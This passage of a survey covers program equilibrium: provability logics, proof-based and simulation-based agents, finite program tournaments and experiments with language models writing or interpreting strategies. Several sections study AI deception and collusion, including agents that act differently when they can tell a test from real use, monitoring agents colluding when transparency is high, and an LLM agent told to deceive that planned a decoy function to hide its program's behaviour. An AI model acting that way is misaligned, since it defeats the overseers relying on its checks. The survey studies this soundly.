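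Another way to get a decidable logic is to keep all the variables and give up most of the connectives. *Quantified Reflection Calculus with one modality* (2020) introduced a logic called QRC₁, whose formulas use only ⊤, predicates, "and", "for every" and ◇, which means "it is consistent that". De Almeida Borges and Joosten proved in that paper that QRC₁ is decidable, and later that it captures exactly the provability principles this language can express. *A Sequent Calculus for the Quantified Reflection Calculus QRC1* (Nedeljković, 2026) shows that its decision problem is NP-complete, so it is no harder than GL's, and probably easier, despite the quantifiers.

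QRC₁ has no "not", "or", "if" or box, so it can't express FairBot's rule, let alone PrudentBot's. It suits agents that compare theories rather than predict actions. In its arithmetical reading, a predicate S(x) stands for a family of theories, one for each x, so a parent agent could use QRC₁ to reason about successors that each rely on a different theory. For example, QRC₁ proves ◇∀x S(x) ⊢ ∀x ◇S(x), which means that if all the theories are consistent together, each is consistent on its own. The converse fails, since theories that are each consistent can contradict each other. QRC₁ also never proves φ ⊢ ◇φ, so no agent in this language can prove its own theory consistent.

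Japaridze's logic, GLP, does without quantifiers but has infinitely many boxes, [0], [1], [2] and so on. On one reading, [0] is provability in PA, and [1] is provability in PA plus every true statement that some mechanical search never succeeds. Higher boxes add more complex truths. Every failure certificate is then an axiom at level 1. This makes level 1 trust PA completely, because [1]([0]A → A) holds for every A:

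- If PA proves A, so does level 1.
- If PA doesn't prove A, then "the search for a PA proof of A fails" is an axiom of level 1, so level 1 refutes [0]A.

A PrudentBot that ran its second test at level 1 would need no further adjustment for opponents whose searches use PA+1, PA+2 or any other PA+n. An agent at level 1 could also approve a successor that acts on PA proofs, though the successor would still be weaker than the agent.

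GLP even allows an agent to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot. Let FairBot¹ cooperate when level 1 proves that its opponent cooperates, so that it never cooperates with DefectBot. Suppose that PA+n proves that FairBot¹ cooperates with WaitFairBotₙ. Level 1 can verify that proof and also proves ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥, so it proves that WaitFairBotₙ cooperates, and FairBot¹ therefore cooperates. PA+n can formalize this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that FairBot¹ cooperates, and both agents cooperate for every n. The same obstacle arises one level up, for a WaitFairBot that uses [1] in place of the ordinary box.

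GLP is PSPACE-complete, like GL, but it remains so even for formulas without propositional letters, which can no longer be evaluated on a simple chain of heights. A decidable logic lets an observer calculate what agents do, but it doesn't make the agents runnable, and GLP's agents are even further from something one could run than GL's. A halting oracle can tell FairBot whether a PA proof exists, but FairBot¹ would need a stronger oracle to learn that no level-1 proof exists.

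### Chance, confidence and bargaining

Leaving probabilities out of GL was a modelling choice, since matches can include them and remain decidable if the probabilities and the agents' tests are restricted. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* defines modal agents that can randomise. Each agent chooses between finitely many mixed strategies, according to what it can prove about its opponents' probabilities. All the probabilities are algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients), and the agents may test only polynomial inequalities. PA can prove or refute any such comparison, so the chain of heights works as before. In matching pennies, both agents can toss a coin, so the game has an equilibrium again.

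Confidence is more complicated because an agent can be unsure of two different things. The first is who its opponent is. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over a finite set of possible opponents instead of the opponent's code. This is the original setting if all the probability is on the true opponent, but the program learns nothing about its opponent if it gets the same distribution whichever opponent it faces. Leaving this kind of uncertainty out of the modal framework was again a choice.

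An agent may also know its opponent's code but be unsure what it will do, as people are unsure about open conjectures. No algorithm can give probability 1 to every sentence PA proves and 0 to every sentence it refutes, because those two sets of sentences are computably inseparable. An agent can only approximate these probabilities and improve them over time. In a comment on the *Modal Combat* post, one reader called the modal approach "increasingly deprecated" and preferred to study decision theory with logical inductors, which assign probabilities in this way.

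Bargaining raises a different difficulty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot's designer already knows which outcome the agents should aim for and writes "cooperate" into the rule. *Infra Bayesian haggling* therefore objects that the results describe agents "crafted for specific games, rather than general reasoners". Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in other games, agents like FairBot merely turn the problem into one of coordination or bargaining. If both players prefer each of two outcomes to no deal, agents can use Löb's theorem to secure either one, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

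Suppose the possible deals are (3, 2), (2, 3) and mixtures of these with the no-deal outcome (0, 0). The first player thinks (3, 2) is fair and the second thinks (2, 3) is. If each insists, both get nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a player should accept any deal that gives the other player no more than they would get from the deal the accepting player considers fair. The best deal acceptable to both is (2, 2). This wastes some of what was available, but neither player gains by exaggerating their idea of fairness.

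Modal agents can follow this rule by going through a list of deals in order and, at the nth deal, searching in PA+n for a proof that the other player will agree to it. Each new deal needs a stronger theory because the agents reach it only after the earlier searches have failed. GL can therefore express bargaining, and one can calculate the result. But both agents must use the same list in the same order, and the logic does not provide one.

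With three players, there may be no stable agreement. In an example from *Modal Combat*, three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins, and any proposal that two of them make is carried out. Whatever the division, two pirates can do better by taking the third one's share. Having modal agents play for the pirates doesn't change this, whether or not the agents can randomise, because the instability comes from the game rather than from the language in which they reason.

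## What do finite games between programs add?

Modal agents have computable outcomes because their language is so restricted. A modeller can instead use nearly any programs, as long as the list is finite and they all halt against one another. The modeller works out every match and enters the payoffs in a table. Choosing a program is then like choosing a row or column in an ordinary game, so standard methods can find every equilibrium, including those in which players pick their programs at random. These methods can also show which equilibrium a population of programs would reach, which Tennenholtz's theorem does not.

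Filling in the table requires a rule for what happens when each program's action depends on the other's. Besides proof search, researchers have tried looking for consistent outcomes and having each program run the other.

### Conditions that refer to each other

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge took the first of these approaches. They borrowed it from model checking, which verifies a system by testing a formula against a model of the system's possible states. Their strategies are decision trees in which each branch has a condition on the players' past, present or future actions. An outcome is coherent if every action in it satisfies the condition on its branch.

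A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can have from zero to four coherent outcomes. The earlier example of a copier facing a player who does the opposite has none. Three outcomes are coherent if Row cooperates exactly when both players cooperate and Column defects exactly when both defect. If each player's rule is to cooperate exactly when it itself cooperates, all four outcomes are coherent, because these rules exclude nothing.

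Van der Hoek and colleagues don't regard it as a defect that a match can have several coherent outcomes or none, since ordinary games can also have several equilibria or no pure ones. But a payoff table needs exactly one entry for each match. Finding a coherent outcome can also be slow, because deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, although checking a proposed outcome takes only polynomial time.

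The difficulty disappears if no decision depends on itself through a chain of conditions. One can then settle the decisions in order, which leaves exactly one coherent outcome. Tit-for-tat in a repeated game has such an order because each move depends only on earlier rounds. Modal agents get a similar order from the chain of heights. Simulation also provides an order, because a program that runs its opponent has to wait for the result before it acts.

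### Running the opponent

Two programs that always run each other never finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, which avoids this by cooperating immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent against the ε-grounded FairBot and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each copy stops the chain with probability ε, so the probability of n or more simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With ε = 0.1, there are nine simulations on average, and the chance of 50 or more is about half a per cent. The last copy in the chain cooperates, and each earlier copy does the same as the copy it ran, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

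The same calculation gives a definite answer where coherent outcomes gave none. Suppose the ε-grounded FairBot plays a program that runs it and does the opposite. If the FairBot cooperates with probability p, its opponent cooperates with probability 1 − p, so

p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p).

With ε = 0.1, p is about 0.53.

Two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium only if ε is small enough. Under the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, a player who always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε. This is at most 2 when ε is at most 1/2. With ε = 0.1, always defecting earns 1.2 instead of 2. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either, because a player who defects with probability d gains d from its own defections, but the opponent then defects with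 probability 0.9d, which lowers the player's payoff by 1.8d. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector, which allow any positive ε up to 2/3.

Unlike the original FairBot, this program is exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. But it is easy to write and can play against programs that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks.

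### Do simulators and provers cooperate?

A population might contain both kinds of FairBot. Oesterheld shows that they cooperate with each other, using Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. The proof-based FairBot then cooperates.
2. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded one, whether it stops immediately or copies its opponent.
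3. PA can verify both steps. It therefore proves "if the ε-grounded FairBot provably cooperates, then it cooperates", and by Löb's theorem it proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates.

CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, this proof doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the implication follows directly from FairBot's code.

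PrudentBot needs an adjustment because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.05, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, and one with θ = 0.99 defects. If θ is at most 1 − ε, any two of these four programs cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

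Oesterheld sets proof length aside. In practice the ε-grounded FairBot would usually have to run its opponent's entire proof search, so against a prover with a large budget it would be no easier to run than the prover itself.

### Three players and a remembered past

With three players, the obvious extension fails. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, and ε is below 1/2, the simulations multiply faster than they stop. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, calculate that the process then halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε = 0.1.

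One solution is for each program to decide in advance how deep its simulations will go. The program reads a list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front, which gives them smaller counts. The simulations then resemble the rounds of a repeated game. A program can check what every program did in earlier rounds and punish the first to defect. These programs halt with probability 1, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite unless they store and reuse the results of repeated computations. With storage, it is polynomial in 1/ε if each program's own rule is quick to compute.

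If the programs share their random numbers, they can achieve in equilibrium any payoffs that the players could produce by coordinated random choices, as long as everyone gets more than their threat point. This nearly matches Tennenholtz's theorem, but the programs don't need to compare their source code.

Some of these equilibria cannot be reached without shared randomness. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, while a pirate who runs off alone gets 14. Two pirates can stop a thief by both hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9, but a single lawyer has no effect. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4 and is written so that each of the other two detects this in simulation at most 3/4 of the time. They detect it independently, so both hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of cases. The first pirate then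 averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs without shared randomness have no equilibrium in which all three pirates cooperate, if the programs can't use failure to halt as a threat. Every such program has a greatest depth of simulation on each run, and the others can detect a deviation at that depth only by simulating more deeply. So one of them can always deviate at depths where the others are unlikely to detect it.

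The problem doesn't arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In these games, independent random numbers are enough to achieve any payoffs that independent choices could produce and that give every player more than their threat point. The Prisoner's Dilemmas above are such games. In the table with payoffs of 0 to 3, defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and the opponent's cooperation always adds 2.

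Sometimes a program can also do better by simulating its opponent more than once. Suppose one player can keep $3 or send it to a second player, who receives $6 and may keep it all or return $4. The second player submits a program that always returns the $4. The first player's program runs it and sends the money only if the simulation returns the $4. With a single run, the second player could gain by submitting a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. The second player would then receive the money with probability 3/4 and keep $3 of it on average, for an expected $2.25 instead of $2. If the first player's program runs the other twice and requires both runs to return the $4, the second player receives the money with probability only 9/16, and the same strategy earns about $1.69. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria simulation can achieve.

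### Eight programs in one table

Duclaux and colleagues include both provers and simulators in one list of programs. Each program gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. FairBot and CupodBot search for proofs in the proof system described earlier, with a large shared budget. DBot, OBot and EBot come from a 2013 tournament. The table gives each program's payoff against the three opponents that matter most.

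| Program | Cooperates when | Against CooperateBot | Against TitForTatBot | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | never | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | its opponent defects against DefectBot | 3 | −1 | −1* |
| OBot | its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
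| EBot | its opponent defects against DefectBot, but cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it | 3 | −1 | −1* |
| FairBot | it proves that its opponent cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot | it finds no proof that its opponent defects | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The starred entries depend on the open question about the length of consistency proofs. They assume that FairBot can't find a short enough certificate that its opponent cooperates. If it can, both entries become 2.

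Duclaux and colleagues found 21 extreme equilibria, from which one can obtain all the others by mixing. They fall into three groups:

- In 16 of them, both players always cooperate. Each player submits FairBot alone, or one of three mixtures: 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 FairBot; 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 FairBot; or 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 FairBot.
- In one, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each averages 1.5.
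- In the other four, both always defect. Each player submits either DefectBot alone or a mixture of 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot.

The fractions in the first group follow from the payoffs in the table. When CooperateBot's share is 2/3, DefectBot averages 2 against the mixture, the same as the cooperators. If the share were any larger, a player would do better by switching to DefectBot. The option of switching to OBot limits TitForTatBot's share in the same way. FairBot is therefore the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and its probability is always at least 1/9.

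Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to see which equilibria a population would reach. Programs meet at random, and a program's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. The simulations started from 1,000 random populations, and all ended in full cooperation. In 955, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot all survived. FairBot was the only survivor in eight, and its final share was never below 15 per cent. FairBot protects the other two, which would otherwise lose out to programs that exploit them.

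### Longer lists and the other answer

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with lists of seven, ten and twelve programs. The same three groups of equilibria appeared each time, with the same probabilities of mutual cooperation. Every population still reached full cooperation with both seven and twelve programs.

With ten programs, only 97.5 per cent of the 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation. The two additions were CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, and DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except FairBot. DefectBot therefore earns 3 from DupocTrollBot, while FairBot earns nothing from it. Some populations became almost entirely DefectBot and OBot, and 23 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. In such a population a rare FairBot gains only when it meets another FairBot, so it spreads very slowly. The list of twelve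 programs adds CIMCIC, which behaves like FairBot towards the original eight, but DupocTrollBot cooperates with it because it isn't FairBot. With these twelve, every run again reached full cooperation.

If the consistency question has the other answer, FairBot and its opponent both cooperate when it plays DBot or EBot, whereas before FairBot defected while they cooperated. The original eight programs then have two more groups of equilibria, one in which both players cooperate with probability 14/27 and one in which they do so with probability 43/147. Of the 1,000 populations, 959 reached full cooperation, and 41 were still at full defection at the end. The success rate is lower than before, possibly because FairBot now earns 2 instead of 3 against DBot or EBot.

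### Seeing only part of the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues next moved from full transparency, where programs read each other's code, to a setting where each program receives only a probability distribution over possible opponents. This distribution depends on which program the opponent submitted, so it acts as a signal.

A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they submit, any signal they receive and any action, they could have submitted another program that looks the same to the opponent but takes that action. A general theorem shows that if both players have such deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, so the signals are useless. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

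To prove this, note that a player in any equilibrium could switch to a lookalike program that plays a best response to the opponent's action. The opponent would receive the same signal, so its action wouldn't change. The switch can't improve the player's payoff in equilibrium, so the original action must already have been a best response. The same argument applies to the other player.

Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing a program on a fixed set of inputs. The program can behave well on all of them and do anything on any other input, so testing deters misbehaviour only if the program can't distinguish tests from real encounters.

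Their experiments use signals that reveal more than this. A behavioural signal gives more probability to programs that play against the listed programs much as the opponent does. A syntactic signal gives more to programs whose code is structured like the opponent's. The transparency level is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so at a level of 0.48 the signal supplies about 1.4 bits.

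Each program also has a caution level, and it cooperates if the signal gives at least that much probability to opponents it would cooperate with under full transparency. FairBot can now be exploited, since its opponent may not be one of those. The next table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, to the nearest hundredth tested.

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
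|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. At caution 0.8 with the behavioural signal, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the behavioural signal where they cycle among four programs and cooperate about a fifth of the time. At caution 1, only full transparency is enough for cooperation, because any weaker signal leaves some probability that the opponent is DefectBot.

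Less cautious programs need less information about code than about behaviour, but the reverse is true for more cautious programs.

Duclaux and colleagues intend the game to model AI agents that are supposed to check each other, with mutual cooperation representing collusion. A designer would therefore want to keep transparency below the threshold. But this advice depends on the open consistency question. If short certificates exist, cooperative equilibria also appear at the higher caution levels in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps above them that contain no such equilibria. Reducing transparency could then make collusion possible again.

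### How much depends on the list?

An equilibrium in a finite table shows only that no player gains by switching to another program on the list. Two DefectBots, however, are in equilibrium whatever programs are allowed. So are two FairBots with a large enough budget, because no program earns more than 2 against an unexploitable opponent.

The mixtures are much more fragile. Suppose someone adds a program that defects if its opponent's text matches TitForTatBot's and cooperates otherwise. TitForTatBot looks only at how this program treats CooperateBot, so it cooperates while the new program defects. The new program earns 3 against TitForTatBot and 2 against each of CooperateBot and FairBot, so switching to it is profitable against any cooperative mixture that includes TitForTatBot. A similar program aimed at CooperateBot rules out the mixture of CooperateBot and FairBot. Of the four cooperative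 strategies, only pure FairBot survives both additions. The trolls that Duclaux and colleagues added targeted CupodBot and FairBot, so they didn't test this weakness in the mixtures.

A less contrived program could have a similar effect. If short certificates exist, PrudentBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against FairBot, so adding PrudentBot to the list would rule out any equilibrium that mixes those two.

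The figures for replicator dynamics also depend on the starting populations. These were drawn uniformly from all possible shares, so adding a second version of DefectBot under another name would make defectors more common at the start. The dynamics cannot introduce a program that is absent from the starting population.

The transparency thresholds depend even more on the list. The behavioural signal compares actions only with those of listed programs, and the syntactic signal depends on how the programs are written. Duclaux and colleagues tried the longer lists only under full transparency, so it is unclear how far the thresholds would move. The theorem on undetectable deviations holds for any finite list, but a program on a long list is more likely to have a lookalike that acts differently. The theorem's condition may therefore be easier to meet on a long list, and a signal that supports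 cooperation among eight programs might fail among eight thousand.

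## What happens when real programs and language models play with readable strategies?

The theorems show what particular programs would do against each other, but not which programs people or AI models would write. Two tournaments on LessWrong let people write their own. In 2013, entrants submitted programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program received its opponent's source code. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that attempts to analyse this code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

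In the version that Duclaux and colleagues use, the 2013 entrants DBot, OBot and EBot each run the opponent against simple programs such as DefectBot and act on the result, without analysing the opponent's text. DBot exploits CooperateBot, but DefectBot exploits DBot. Two copies of DBot defect against each other, and so do two copies of OBot, but two copies of EBot cooperate.

For the second tournament, in 2014, the organisers built simulation into the language that entrants used. A program could request a simulation of its opponent, which the system would run in an isolated sandbox. Glass describes this as a response to the failed analysis of 2013, and notes that programs that run each other without this feature risk an endless regress.

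The 2013 result is consistent with the theorems about FairBot, which guarantee that no opponent can exploit it. But total scores also depend on which other programs enter. If many of them rely on crude tests, a program that plays at random may do well simply because the tests can't classify it.

### Three explanations for cooperation

Language models can now write strategies and interpret other people's. If two of them cooperate, the theory suggests that each has verified what the other will do. They might instead be recognising text that resembles their own, as CliqueBot does. Or they might cooperate out of habit, since their training data contain many stories and textbooks in which cooperation is the right answer. An experiment can separate these explanations by varying the opponent:

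| Opponent | If the agent verifies conduct | If it recognises similar text | If it cooperates from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator with unfamiliar text | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| A defector with similar text | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| An opponent it can't read | defects | defects | cooperates |

Real agents may combine all three, and a repeated game adds another possibility, which is that agents simply respond to each other's past moves.

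### Can language models predict a program's behaviour?

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed twelve language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public Python library. They asked the models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and ran the strategies to get the correct answers. To keep models from recognising a famous strategy by its name, they also made a version of the code without comments or informative class names, and another in which meaningless strings replaced nearly all the names.

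The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time on the original code, 88.0 per cent without the class names and 84.2 per cent with meaningless names throughout. Names therefore mattered little, although a model could still recognise a well-known strategy such as tit-for-tat from its structure. Other models did much better when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code.

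Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's results don't include the score for always answering "yes", which would make these scores easier to interpret. The models did significantly worse on the 85 strategies that use randomness, but some of those errors may be bad luck, since running such a strategy again can give a different answer. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

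The test is also easier than FairBot's task in that the strategy's opponent always cooperates, so the prediction never depends on what the predictor itself will do.

### Language models that write programs

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write the programs over ten stages. In each stage, each agent read its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program in Python. The two programs received each other's current code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

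The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with three kinds of agent. They told the first only to maximise its score, the second to do so as cooperatively as possible, and the third to deceive its opponent where that would help.

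The cooperative agents earned moderately less against the other two kinds than against each other. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Only the deceptive agents used feints with any frequency, according to GPT-4o's classification of the programs.

The researchers traced how the opponent's code affected each program's decisions and found that its influence was greatest in the first stage and then dropped sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat needs only the history of play, so it can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if the programs can't read each other's code. The cooperation in these later stages is therefore weak evidence for program equilibrium.

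Code still mattered between stages, when the agents decided what to write next. GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent of the later strategies as developed independently of the opponent's previous program. But reading an opponent's previous program doesn't verify its current one. In the Coin Game, for example, one deceptive agent worked out from its opponent's last program that the opponent followed a predictable greedy rule. It copied this rule into its own program to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move. The program didn't read the opponent's current code, so its predictions could fail if the opponent had changed its rule.

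In its written strategy, the same agent planned to disguise its program with a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule and with comments that didn't mention simulation. The final program has no decoy and no comments.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated how a population of the three kinds of agent would evolve. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested agents took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three sets of instructions, not all the programs a player could submit. Each agent could look for a better reply at each stage of rewriting, but nobody searched systematically for one.

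### Do similar programs recognise each other?

Another experiment was meant to test similarity directly. Two agents based on DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs that were supposed to compare the opponent's code with their own and cooperate if the two were similar enough. The programs played twenty rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Across ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Other researchers have trained neural networks that see only a similarity score.

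This looks like a version of CliqueBot that tolerates differences in wording, but similarity may not explain the cooperation. The instructions also advised the agents to consider cooperating at first, and to fall back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat programs would have cooperated in every round without comparing code. The experiment did not pair the programs with opponents whose code was very different, or with defectors whose code looked much the same, so it does not show that similarity made the difference.

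### Strategies written in prose

Glass uses short documents instead of code as strategies. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and must either share them equally with the other player or take them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against itself.

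A player who receives *v* units gets a payoff of ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Adding each player's payoffs from the two roles makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual sharing gives each player 6.87, and mutual taking gives each 4.11. If only one player shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55. If payoffs were just the units received, mutual sharing and mutual taking would both give each player 60 in total, so the players would gain nothing by cooperating.

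The nine strategies contain only about 500 words altogether, and several resemble programs from the formal theory:

- **Generous** always shares, like CooperateBot.
- **Selfish** always takes, like DefectBot.
- **Mirror** shares exactly if the recipient would share with it. This is FairBot's aim without the proof search.
- **Chivalry** treats each recipient as that recipient would treat Generous, which is TitForTatBot's rule.
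- **Cooperation coalition** takes from unconditional cooperators, like PrudentBot. It also takes from others that share too freely.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as interpreter, Mirror came first with 59.06 points, just ahead of Cooperation coalition with 59.01. Chivalry was third with 57.65. Generous scored 48.08 and Selfish came last with 40.43. Each of the bottom six strategies was weakly dominated, meaning some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

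Two strategies that cooperate conditionally can fail to cooperate with each other because they treat a third strategy differently. Cooperation coalition takes from Chivalry because Chivalry shares with Generous, which subsidises defectors. Chivalry takes from the coalition because the coalition takes from Generous.

This conflict also affects which strategies survive in a population. Under strong selection, about 80 per cent of random starting populations end up split equally among Mirror, Cooperation coalition and a third strategy that shares with reciprocators. In the rest, Mirror, Chivalry and Generous survive along with two other cooperative strategies. This resembles the finite program game, where FairBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot usually survived.

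### The interpreter's own preference

When Mirror plays itself, each copy should share if and only if the other would. Mutual sharing and mutual taking both satisfy this rule. Löb's theorem resolves the same ambiguity for FairBot, but no proof search resolves it here, so the language model had to choose, and it chose sharing.

Claude's reasoning in a related match explains why. To decide whether Mirror should share with another strategy, Claude had to work out what a population of Mirrors would do. It compared Mirror to tit-for-tat, called it cooperative and concluded that the copies would share. Glass thinks this is probably what the author of such a strategy would want, but accepts that logic doesn't require it. He calls the choice "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy".

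This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments of a cooperative habit that a model probably learned in training, though the model here is the interpreter rather than a player. One could test for the habit by rewriting Mirror as the logically equivalent rule "take exactly if the recipient would take from me". The same swap of sharing for taking turns FairBot into CupodBot, which defects against itself when it has no proof budget. If a language model still chose sharing after the rewrite, its preference for cooperation would be a better explanation than the form of the rule.

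Glass repeated all 81 decisions with two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 78. A safety filter wrongly blocked Fable 5 in eight rounds, and another Claude model replaced it in those rounds. Most disagreements were about borderline judgements, such as whether a strategy was generous enough to count as subsidising defectors. The results therefore depend little on which of these models interprets the strategies. But the models may all have learned the same habits, so their agreement doesn't show that the strategies alone determine the outcome.

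Each strategy states what it responds to, which can be the recipient's conduct or its text. Mirror responds to what the recipient would do, while Anti-exploiter responds partly to whether the recipient's text could be described as kind, cooperative or generous. But the interpreter acts on the published document itself, so the game leaves out the risk that an agent's real policy differs from the one it shows.

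The language model in this game is a referee and has no stake in the outcome. Models that play for themselves may be less cooperative. Glass cites a 2026 benchmark, CoopEval, which found that models with stronger reasoning defect more readily in single-round games. He suggests these models might cooperate if they could read each other's policies, but his tournament doesn't test this because the models in it don't choose their own strategies.

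### AI as a prover

A language model can try to prove what a program will do instead of predicting it. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a system that does this. The paper comes from the same group as the larger Lean development on bounded proofs and predates it. The researchers first formalised nine programs in Lean and proved the outcomes of all 45 pairings by hand, including each program's match with itself. They then built an AI pipeline that turns plain-language descriptions of strategies into theorems about outcomes, which Lean checks. The pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 results without human help.

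That is 89 per cent, close to o4-mini's accuracy at predicting behaviour from code, but the failures have different consequences. A wrong prediction could lead an agent to cooperate with a defector. If the pipeline fails, it produces no theorem, so an agent that follows FairBot's rule would defect. The agent might miss a chance to cooperate, but the failure wouldn't expose it to exploitation.

Unlike a FairBot, the pipeline proves theorems about a match from outside and doesn't have to act on them. It can also use all of Lean, which is strong enough to prove that the programs' own proof system is sound. Two agents built around such pipelines would again face the question of what each can prove about the other.

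The programs are also small and written in a language designed for the purpose. Glass calls formally verifying an arbitrary program written by a hostile author "hopeless in practice". The pipeline's success is evidence that AI can automate proofs in this setting, but it doesn't refute that judgement.

### Agents that cannot read each other

Most language models can't inspect each other's weights, and weights are much harder to interpret than a short program anyway. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* therefore replaces mutual reading with a binding commitment. The game is a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, but may defect because cooperating alone is risky. Each agent declares "cooperate" or "defect" to a software wrapper, which makes the declarations binding.

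For example, suppose the wrapper makes both agents cooperate if both declare "cooperate", and defect otherwise. Declaring "cooperate" then never hurts an agent, because it leads to the better outcome if the other agent also declares "cooperate" and makes no difference if the other declares "defect", since both then defect anyway.

Ondras proves in Lean that declaring "cooperate" is weakly dominant in every two-player Stag Hunt with two actions, and extends the result to a class of games with more players. Mutual defection can still be an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium for which no other outcome is better for everyone.

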